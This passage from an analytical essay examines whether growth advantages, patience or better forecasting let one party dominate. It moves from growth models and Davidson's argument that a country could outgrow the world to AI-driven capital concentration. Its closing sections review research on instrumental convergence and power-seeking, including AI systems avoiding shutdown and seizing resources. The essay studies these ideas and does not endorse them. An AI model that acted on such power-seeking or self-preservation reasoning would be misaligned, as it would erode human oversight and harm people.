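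Coexistence below *p* = 1 is less secure than the formula suggests. As a party shrinks towards zero, its growth rate per unit of size, kx^(p−1), rises without limit, so no party can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, consider this an artefact of the formula. They modelled genetic strands that stop copying when they pair with their own kind. This pairing slows common types but leaves rare ones with a finite growth rate, and only a limited number of types could coexist.

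They then added a type whose free strands did not pair up, so it grew exponentially. Every increase in the total went to this type while the amounts of the others stayed the same, and this could happen even if it copied more slowly than they did. In a changing environment, chance losses could then gradually wipe the others out. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) had found that an established exponential grower could never keep out a sub-exponential newcomer, but that result relies on the simple growth law Kovács and colleagues criticise. In their own model, the newcomer gets in only if its growth rate when rare is higher than the exponential grower's.

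Chance also weakens coexistence. In simulations with random births and losses, *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* found that nearly all types survived together when populations were large and copying rates differed little. So a party that escapes whatever slows the others might take nearly all later growth, even though its rivals keep everything they have.

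### Ceilings and local competition

Limited resources eventually stop growth. In the simplest model of such a ceiling, which Schweitzer also covers, growth follows dx/dt = ax − bx² and levels off at a/b. If each party has its own ceiling, the final shares depend only on the ceilings.

Suppose one party starts with 1 unit and initially grows 10% a year, while its rival starts with 99 units and initially grows 2% a year. Each has a ceiling of 1,000 units. The faster party's share of the total peaks at about 69% after 90 years, then falls to 54% by year 200 and eventually to 50%, because the slower party reaches the same ceiling.

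The faster party keeps gaining share even under a shared ceiling if crowding slows both parties by the same amount. The difference between their growth rates remains, so the log-odds keep rising after the total has stopped growing. The faster party then expands by shrinking the other, as a firm does when it takes customers from a rival in a market that has stopped growing.

The outcome also depends on who competes with whom. Zanette (2018), in *Complex spatial organization in a simple model of resource allocation*, modelled agents that receive resources each round in proportion to what they produced in the previous one. When all the agents drew on one pool, the most productive ended up with everything. Sharing even a small fraction of the resources equally each round prevented this. Several agents also survived if an agent's productivity fell as its resources grew.

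Zanette then placed the agents in a ring and let each compete only with its two neighbours. About half died out. No two survivors were adjacent, and all held equal resources. More productive agents were more likely to survive, but even the most productive could die out, and some very unproductive ones survived. When every agent competed with every other, there was again a single winner.

Zanette's agents can't move, merge or attack one another, so we can learn little from the model about any particular economy. But it does show that the persistence argument depends on the parties competing for the same things. Distance, borders and specialised markets can help weaker parties survive, and a technology that joins separate markets would remove some of that protection.

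### How long luck can last

In practice, growth rates vary from year to year. Suppose one party grows 2 percentage points a year faster on average, and both parties' rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. The faster party has about a one in three chance of having lost share after 10 years, and about an 8% chance after 100 years.

Luck lasts much longer when early gains make later gains more likely. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, studied contests in which two parties receive resources one unit at a time. If they hold *X* and *Y* units, and the first is *r* times as fit as the second, the first gets the next unit with probability

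rX/(rX + Y)

The fitter party always leads in the end, but it can need a long time to get there. In one simulated contest, both parties started with one unit and the fitter had a 10% advantage. The fitter party fell behind early and took the lead for good only after 69,426 steps. With the same random draws but a 20% advantage, it won quickly.

For a 10% advantage and this start, the chance that the contest lasts beyond *t* steps eventually falls no faster than t^(−0.1), so making *t* ten times larger reduces it by about a fifth at most. If the units already held had no effect on who got the next one, the chance would fall by about 90% with every additional 1,000 steps.

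The lead rarely changes hands when the parties differ in fitness, even in very long contests. The weaker party could lead for most of the contest, and an observer could reasonably conclude that it had won.

The number of steps exaggerates the delay if the total grows exponentially. Going from 2 units to about 69,000 takes only 15 doublings, or about 450 years if the total doubles every 30 years, roughly as national economies have done recently.

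Other work adds chance to the growth law. The parties are equally fit, and each new unit goes to one of them with probability proportional to that party's current size raised to the power *p*. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) starts from the known result that when *p* is above 1, one party receives every new unit from some point on. When *p* equals 1, the shares settle at random values, and when *p* is below 1, they become equal.

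*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives a general condition: one party eventually receives everything exactly when the sum of 1/*F*(*j*) over all *j* is finite, where *F*(*j*) is the pull of a party that holds *j* units. For one party to lead for good, only the sum of 1/*F*(*j*)² has to be finite, which here means that *p* is above 1/2. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* describes the range between 1/2 and 1, where one party eventually takes a permanent lead without receiving everything. That leader may be far from dominant, with only slightly more than half, because the shares still even out when *p* is below 1.

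Oliveira asks how quickly a clear leader appears between two parties when *p* is above 1. The chance that none has appeared after *n* units falls in proportion to n^(1−p). Multiplying *n* by ten cuts that chance by 90% when *p* is 2, but by only a fifth when *p* is 1.1. But once a party has 52% of a large total, its share is very unlikely ever to fall to 51%. So under superexponential growth, an agent that only survives the early period may face a rival whose small lead is already permanent.

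### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to the country that leads in AI in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He asks whether that country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone. He calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would intervene militarily.

Davidson first argues that AGI would make economic growth superexponential. Today, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all physical and mental work, it could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

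If he is right about growth, a lead in time becomes a much larger lead in output. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and one produces 50% more than the other. When growth is 3% a year, the larger country is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much as its rival, or over 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

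This simple version treats each country as a closed economy. When countries trade, the trading bloc grows as one unit. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the countries producing the other 75% traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks a leader in AI might come to produce nearly all of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, with an average growth advantage of only about half a percentage point a year. If AI raised US output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would go from 25% to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

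No country can make everything it needs, and making advanced chips requires steps carried out in several countries. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with 60% of the total would still have 60%. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. When output doubles every year or faster, a temporary loss matters little compared with a permanent lead.

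Davidson finds technology diffusion a much stronger objection. The leading country has to make discoveries, while the others can copy them. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century partly by adopting technology that already existed. AI developers have copied one another too. Davidson thinks merely announcing o1, an OpenAI model that improved when given more computing time on a problem, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

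The faster a follower copies the leader's discoveries, the smaller the leader's eventual share. Suppose two economies start equal, discoveries give one a 2-point advantage in annual growth, and copying removes 2% of the gap each year, where the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. The gap then grows toward 0.02/0.02 = 1, which gives the leader 73% of the combined total. If copying removed only 0.4% of the gap each year, the leader's share would approach 99.3%.

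To keep copying slow, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson expects strong pressure to sell, because AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are abroad. American AI might direct German workers in German factories, for example, and the new robots would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German owners might keep most of the gains.

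Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

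Stated US policy works partly against this. The White House's January 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could separate the leading economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. It also says the administration wants to achieve global dominance in AI by exporting technology. Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they are also one of the main ways technology spreads.

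Allies might also hesitate to set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

His second argument is about unclaimed resources, mainly in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone else. But a country with 60% of world output may not be able to take more than 60% of this energy, since other countries would have a strong incentive to claim their own part. If claims are proportional to output, claiming resources in space doesn't increase any country's share.

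A temporary lead could still become permanent. If each country has its own ceiling on output, the others catch up after the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing. But if a country with 90% of world output takes 90% of the solar system's resources, the others can no longer reach its level. Its lead then has to last only until it has claimed those resources and can hold on to them.

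### A smaller party with a short lead

Davidson also finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to build more than half of the world's physical capital before its rivals caught up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and a nine-month lead would pass that figure only if its capital doubled every month, reaching $512 trillion.

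Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later decided to measure the time from after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. The company would then have much better AI when it started building, and he now considers the scenario more plausible than he did at first.

Some critics go further and argue that even a small country could turn a lead of several months into dominance, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. If AI made the country's progress 100 times faster, it would make 50 years of normal progress in six months. Rivals without comparable AI would still be reverse-engineering its products at human speed, and each product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems would hold the important secrets and few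 people would know enough to leak them.

In the earlier calculation, the leader would end up with practically everything if discovery became 100 times faster and copying stayed at its old pace. If copying also became 100 times faster, the leader would still stop at 73%. Davidson argues that copying would speed up too, because other countries would also have AI, either their own or bought from the leader's companies. He adds that copying should be easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues.

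The critics' scenario also needs extremely fast growth in the physical economy. A country with 0.5% of world output would have to double its output relative to everyone else's about every 24 days to reach half of world output in six months. Existing companies could slow this growth. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and make a deal with a rival instead. The critics reply that a superintelligent AI could get around such companies, for instance by buying them or hiring away their suppliers and staff.

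Davidson accepts that a party with most of the useful physical capital could outgrow everyone else, and the critics accept that a lagging country could catch up if the software explosion ended many years before the industrial one. They disagree mainly about how soon others would have comparable AI and how fast factories and robots could multiply. Considering only the economics, Davidson still thinks a company with a six-month lead probably would not outgrow everyone else.

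## Do the most patient investors end up owning everything?

A lead that comes from patience might last much longer than a lead in technology, which ends once rivals copy the technology. To match a patient investor, rivals would have to spend less now, which impatient ones don't want to do. In economists' standard model of this, the most patient household eventually owns all the capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other property used in production. The model is the clearest case in which a long goal horizon leads to dominance, at least over property.

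### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

The idea comes from Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey imagined families that live forever and discount future wellbeing at constant rates that differ between families. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps saving, because the reward for waiting is more than it requires. One whose discount rate is above the interest rate runs down its capital and then borrows as much as it can. Ramsey also assumed a finite income at which a person has everything worth having, which he called bliss, and a subsistence income that is just enough to stay alive. In equilibrium, the thrifty families all reach bliss and the others live at subsistence.

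Ramsey's thrifty class could contain many families. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a stronger result, now associated with Ramsey, that the single most patient household owns all the capital in the steady state. The model has no bliss level, and households earn wages but can't borrow against them. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less output, so the interest rate falls. In the steady state it equals the most patient household's discount rate. That rate is too low to make saving worthwhile for any other household, so the others hold no capital and live on their wages. The most patient household still doesn't receive all the income. If wages make up two-thirds of national income, its capital earns the other third.

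The saving rule shows how this happens. Suppose someone with wealth *w* earns a return *r*, discounts the future at a rate *ρ*, and gets satisfaction ln(*c*) from spending *c* a year. This is log utility, under which a 10% rise in spending adds the same satisfaction to a rich person as to a poor one. The best plan is to spend a fixed fraction *ρ* of wealth every year, so

dw/dt = rw − ρw = (r − ρ)w

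At a return of 5%, a saver with a discount rate of 1% spends 1% of their wealth a year, and the rest grows at 4%. A saver with a discount rate of 3% spends 3%, and their wealth grows at 2%. The difference in growth is 2 points a year whatever the return. If they start with equal wealth, the patient saver holds 88% of their combined wealth after 100 years and 99% after 230. The patient saver spends only a third as much as the other at first, and takes 55 years to catch up.

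In Becker's steady state, only the ranking of discount rates matters, so a household with a rate of 1% eventually displaces one with a rate of 1.1%. But with a gap that small, the more patient household would take about 4,600 years to go from an equal share to 99%. Ramsey warned that even in a simpler case, where everyone is equally patient, the economy might take centuries to reach equilibrium or might only approach it.

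### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that nobody seizes or taxes the savings, that preferences never change, that heirs keep to the plan and that both savers earn the same return. Small changes to these assumptions are enough to remove the patient saver's advantage:

| Change to the example | Patient saver's growth advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 2 points a year |
| 2% yearly levy on the patient saver's wealth only | None |
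| 2% yearly levy on both savers' wealth | 2 points a year |
| Patient saver earns 3% while the other earns 5% | None |
| Every third heir of the patient saver has a discount rate of 7% | None, on average |

The levy lowers the patient saver's return from 5% to 3%. This saver still spends 1% of their wealth a year, so their wealth now grows at 2%, the same rate as the other saver's. A 40% tax on the patient saver's investment income would have the same effect. A uniform levy would slow both savers equally and preserve the patient saver's advantage, so the tax has to be heavier on the saver whose wealth grows faster.

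Governments can do this by taxing larger fortunes or incomes at higher rates. In *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, Sorger (2002) found that under a progressive income tax there are infinitely many steady states in which every household owns some capital. In *Optimal Progressive Capital Income Taxes in the Infinite Horizon Model*, Saez (2013) studied a tax on capital income that applies only above a wealth threshold. Under certain conditions on preferences and the initial distribution of wealth, the best such tax brings every large fortune down to a finite level.

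Even rare confiscation can stop the patient saver from ending up with nearly everything. The saver needs 230 years to reach 99% of all wealth. If the risk of losing everything is 2% a year, the chance of keeping the fortune that long is about 1%. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, it is 63%.

The table's last row may be the hardest problem for a family. A single heir with a discount rate of 7% would cancel the extra growth from two patient generations of the same length. Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs. Each person starts adult life with no capital, saves for a while and spends everything before death. Patient people hold more capital than impatient people of the same age, but the total held by patient people stays constant, so nobody takes over. An organisation or a piece of software that never dies would avoid this problem if its preferences stayed the same.

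New arrivals can also stop one household from owning everything. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* models an economy in which new households keep arriving with no wealth. When capital and labour are substitutes in production, wealth per person has exactly one steady state. Depending on the conditions, the most patient households either own all the capital or share it with less patient ones.

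Limits on borrowing also help impatient households by stopping them from signing away their future wages, so the patient household never gets those as well. Ramsey thought that without such limits, the impatient would borrow until they could barely live on what was left after paying the interest. Modern bankruptcy law and bans on debt bondage make it harder for creditors to enforce such debts.

Another problem is that Becker's proof assumes households take the interest rate as given, but a household that owned all the capital would notice that its own saving was pushing the rate down. It might save less to keep the rate high, which could make saving worthwhile for others. Sorger modelled households with this market power and found that it, too, can leave more than one household with capital.

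Even under all of Becker's assumptions, the prediction depends on whether the interest rate falls. According to Hayashi, if the rate stays fixed, households split into two groups, one whose wealth grows without limit and one whose wealth shrinks towards nothing. A household can therefore be patient enough to grow richer forever while its share of all wealth goes to zero.

### When better forecasters win

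Markets can also reward accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied economies whose members disagree about how likely future events are. They first assumed complete markets, in which people can buy a contract that pays out on any possible event. In such markets, only discount rates and beliefs determine who still has wealth in the long run, whatever people's attitudes to risk.

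Suppose each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and two equally patient traders with log utility bet against each other on the weather. One believes the chance of a wet year is 50% and the other believes it is 60%. Relative to the accurate trader's wealth, the mistaken trader's wealth rises by 20% in a wet year and falls by 20% in a dry one. After one wet year and one dry year, it is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting level, a loss of about 2% a year. The mistake therefore reduces the trader's relative wealth about as fast as a discount rate 2 points higher would. A trader who discounted at 1% and made this mistake would roughly keep pace with an accurate trader who discounted at 3%.

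Capability can become wealth this way, since a more capable agent should forecast better. But the benefit shrinks quickly as rivals' forecasts improve. A trader who believed 51% instead of 60% would lose only about 0.02% a year, so the accurate trader would need about a hundred times as long to drive them out.

Blume and Easley found that, other things equal, the market favours traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth, even if they don't yet know it. Among these, it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to learn about, who lose less while they learn. Alvaro Sandroni had published a closely related model in 2000. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that when only the most accurate trader is left, the market can no longer average out people's opposite mistakes. The survivor may still be badly wrong,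 since surviving only requires being more accurate than the other traders.

When markets are incomplete, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive. If nobody sells contracts on the weather, a trader who expects too many wet years can't make the bets that would lose them money. Mistaken beliefs can even help, because someone who exaggerates the chance of a disaster they can't insure against may save more than a better forecaster and end up richer. Blume and Easley show that in such markets attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and accurate beliefs are no longer a reliable advantage.

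Real markets are incomplete, partly because people can't insure against every change in politics, health or technology, and partly by design. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) consider when people with different beliefs would be better off under borrowing limits, transaction costs or other restrictions on trade. In a later paper, Blume and Easley show that even in complete markets the survival conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still vanish.

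### Thellusson, Franklin and the monasteries

People have tried to build enormous fortunes through very long saving plans. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 and left most of his fortune, around £600,000, to accumulate until all the sons, grandsons and great-grandsons living at his death had died. Certain male descendants would then share it. The last survivor died in 1856. At 5% compound interest, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by then.

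Thellusson's family went to court to overturn the will and lost, with the House of Lords ruling against them in 1805. Parliament had meanwhile passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to stop others from copying him. For most wills, it limited accumulation to 21 years after death, long enough at 5% to multiply a sum by 2.8 instead of 18. The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's will, but by the usual account, lawsuits and poor management consumed so much that the fund was not much larger at the end than at the start. The plan kept impatient heirs from spending the money early, but it failed because the fund didn't earn and keep the market return.

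(The law has since become more favourable to such plans. In 2009 Parliament removed the limit on accumulation for most new private trusts in England and Wales, though it kept a 21-year limit for many charitable ones.)

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for a 200-year plan, which ran its full term. In Boston, the selectmen and the ministers of three churches were to lend the money to married craftsmen under 25, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. Borrowers were to repay over ten years at 5% interest, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and reinvest the rest, which would grow to £4,061,000 after a second century.

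That came to about $36 million for the two funds together. They were actually worth $6.5 million in 1991, according to Yenawine's *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995). If both funds had made the planned payments after the first century, annual returns only about 0.2 percentage points below plan would explain the difference, because each fund would have had about £7,000 left after those payments instead of £31,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* blames incompetence, lack of interest, defaults, incomplete records and graft. Boston's fund ended with about twice as much as Philadelphia's. Boston had taken fewer risks, while Philadelphia had lent more of its money to individual tradesmen, as Franklin wanted.

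As in Thellusson's case, Franklin's funds didn't earn the return the plan assumed, but they would have shrunk relative to national income even if they had. From 1790 to 1990, US national income rose more than 30,000-fold in money terms, by standard estimates, because prices, population and output per person all increased. The funds grew about 730-fold, and Franklin's forecast implied about 4,000-fold. Even if the cities had spent nothing and earned 5% every year, the funds would have grown only about 17,000-fold.

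English monasteries were a closer match for Ramsey's undying families. A monastery had no heirs to divide its estate, and church law restricted the sale of its land. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand", because monasteries rarely gave up land once they had it. In 1279, Edward I's Statute of Mortmain prohibited further transfers of land to the Church, though the Crown later sold licences that allowed them. By the 1530s monasteries held perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the country's land.

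Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII's government closed all the monasteries, about 800 houses, and took their property. The Crown then sold much of the land to pay for wars. Many of these houses had survived for centuries, so ageing and careless heirs had not destroyed them. They fell because their property was not secure, and they were worth confiscating partly because they were wealthy. They are weaker evidence about patience itself, since they gained much of their land through gifts and spent a good deal of their income.

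None of the three came close to owning everything. Thellusson's and Franklin's funds earned less than planned, and the government took the monasteries' land. Confiscation probably becomes more likely as a fortune grows, because there is more to take. We can't tell from three cases how often such plans fail, and these three are famous partly because they were so ambitious.

### If AI could replace labour

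In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI could make something like Becker's result come true. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless a war, a wasteful heir or a government interrupts the process.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. For most of modern history, capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20 and 40%. If robots and AI could do all the work, or provide close substitutes for it, extra capital would not need extra workers, so its return could stay high and capital's share of income could rise towards 100%. They leave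 open when this might happen.

In Becker's steady state, less patient households keep their wages and the most patient household's capital stops growing. But under full automation, wages would become a negligible part of total income, though they might be high in absolute terms, and the patient would keep accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel conclude that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and within that group to those who saved most and invested for the long run.

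Faster growth would not necessarily bring this about any sooner. In the earlier example, the patient saver's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the other saver's whether the return is 5% or 50%, so reaching 99% still takes 230 years. At a 5% return, the two savers put aside 80% and 40% of their investment income. If they kept saving those fractions at a 50% return, the gap would be 20 points and the patient saver would reach 99% in 23 years. The timing therefore depends largely on how people would respond to returns that nobody has yet experienced.

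Trammell and Patel also expect some of the old obstacles to weaken. They suggest that people could use AI and better trusts to bind their heirs, who would have a strong reason to comply because a family that spent its capital could no longer rebuild its fortune by working. Everyone with the same budget would get equally good investment advice, which would remove much of the incompetence that held back Franklin's funds. Preventing confiscation, however, takes political or military power as well as good management. They think a more stable world locked in by AI might end the shocks that have reset fortunes in the past, but they assume that stability.

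Patience would not be enough for someone who started poor. Large investors can often earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that most small savers can't. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote their essay. If a rich family earned 3 percentage points more than a poor one, the poor family would still fall behind even if it were 2 points more patient. Trammell and Patel advise anyone far from the top to take unusually large risks, which will probably ruin them but are their only hope of catching up.

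They recommend that those already at the top follow something close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly stake money on an even-odds bet that wins 60% of the time. The Kelly rule is to stake 20% of wealth each time, which gives typical growth of about 2% per bet. Staking 40% slowly loses money, and staking everything soon leads to ruin. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the probability that Kelly-like investors own at least 99% of the world, or any other share short of all of it, tends to 1 over time.

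In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but sees a share near 100% as an extreme case. The share could get that high if machines became perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have a comparative advantage. It could also get that high if the return on capital stayed above the cost of depreciation plus the reward savers require, however much capital already existed. Land, energy or some other bottleneck could eventually push that return lower.

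Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers require a 3% return, capital has to earn 33% a year forever. Albrecht thinks capital's share might instead stop at 60, 70 or 80%.

This is a good objection to the claim that capital would earn all the income, but a weaker one to the claim that a few people would own all the capital. Albrecht assumes that all savers are equally impatient. If their impatience differs and accumulation stops at a finite level, Becker's result applies and the most patient household still ends up with all the capital. With a capital share of 70%, that household would receive 70% of national income, about twice what it would receive with today's capital share.

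Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt the workers it was supposed to help. Savers who need a certain after-tax return will save less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it, which leaves less capital per worker and lowers wages. A worldwide tax would stop people from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but prefer it to unlimited inequality. Lower wages would do serious harm while people still depended on them, but a progressive tax could keep the largest fortunes from outgrowing the rest.

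The tax would also be hard to enforce if only some countries imposed it. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could also require rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as the United States already does with charitable foundations. They add that if governments permanently capped inequality, the people with the most children might come to dominate instead.

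## Would a capable AI with long-term goals seek dominance?

Becker's most patient household ends up with all the capital by saving, whether or not it wants to own everything. An AI system with long-term goals might seek control on purpose, because control would help it get what it wants. This would supply the tendency toward dominance that the persistence argument needs. The usual reason to expect an AI to seek control is instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means help achieve a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake).

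### The instrumental convergence thesis

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably all have certain "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless counteracted. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis, arguing that some means would raise the chance of success for so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

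He lists five instrumental goals. An agent that survives can continue working towards its final goal, and one that keeps its present final goal will still want to achieve it. Greater intelligence should help it choose better actions. Better technology and more resources should help it carry them out.

Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent AI might want only to calculate the digits of pi. It could often calculate more digits with more computers, and people might get in its way or switch it off, so it would have a reason to take resources from people and to remove them as a threat.

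Bostrom adds several qualifications. He thinks "drive" is a misleading word, because an agent can pursue a means without any urge to do so, as people do when they file their tax returns. The drawbacks of a means can also outweigh its benefits. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also change its final goals on purpose, for example to make others believe its promises.

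Bostrom's argument about resources is strongest for a singleton. Once an agent can build self-replicating space probes, launching a single one could gain it much of the reachable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter for computers and defences. But Bostrom says that an agent without such technology, or one competing with others of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile. So the case for unlimited acquisition, like the wise-singleton threshold, mainly applies to an agent that has already overcome its rivals. An AI that still had rivals would often have some reason to want more power, but we can't tell from the thesis how much it would risk to get it.

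### Why most goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a certain reward. A discount factor, *γ*, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts *γ^t* times as much as an immediate one, so an agent with *γ* near 1 barely discounts the future, and one with *γ* near 0 chooses almost entirely by the reward at its next step.

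They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here *R(s)* is the reward for being in state *s* now, and *V\*(s, γ)* is the total discounted reward from acting as well as possible from now on. *E* is the average over reward functions, each representing a possible goal. The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

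Turner's walkthrough of the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives a small example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the type of model just described.) The agent can eat candy now or wait. If it eats the candy, it stays in that state forever. If it waits, it can then choose chocolate or a hug, and it stays with that choice forever. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

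The largest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that has taken the candy has one possible future, so its power is 1/2. An agent that has waited can pick the better of two futures, so its power is 2/3. Waiting is therefore the power-seeking choice.

How often is it also the best choice? Write *c* for the candy's reward, *w* for the reward while waiting, and *m* for the better of chocolate and hug. Candy is worth *c* per step, and waiting is worth (1 − *γ*)*w* + *γm*. Since *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that waiting is better equals the average value of waiting:

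(1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

The middle column below shows this chance when waiting leads to a choice of two final states, and the last column shows it for 99.

| Discount factor *γ* | Waiting is best, 2 later options | Waiting is best, 99 later options |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 94% |
| Near 1 | 67% | 99% |

The tendency is strongest when the agent barely discounts the future, because nearly all the value then comes from the final state, and waiting gives the agent more final states to choose from. An agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from having those options.

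The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose candy, chocolate and hug have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent barely discounts. There are six possible orders. Candy is best in two of them, and waiting is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different rewards. Turner and colleagues prove this kind of symmetry much more generally. If one action gives the agent a copy of every option that another gives, and perhaps more, then at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. (The theorem has some further conditions about which states the agent can reach in other ways.)

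Shutdown is usually a single state from which the agent can reach no others. Most reward functions therefore make it best to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions would favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

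Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with *γ* near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorem covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and they note that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments.

Even in these simple worlds, the action that brings more power is not always best for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so large gains for a few can outweigh small losses for many.

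Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the work to agents that choose partly at random or learn from experience. They found that many decision-making methods are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting such as the goal can redirect the agent to different outcomes. The argument therefore no longer requires perfect rationality. But in 2023 Turner added a note to his walkthrough calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of the role of reward in training. Developers use reward as a signal to change a system's behaviour, and the trained system does not necessarily want the reward.

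### When power predicts what an agent will do

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions about goals. His agent moves through a decision tree where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and every path ends in an outcome. Each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

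To represent our ignorance of its goals, he gives the agent a random utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. The random process treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences, except that the agent can't be indifferent between everything. The agent then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Tarsney considers four ways to define a wider range:

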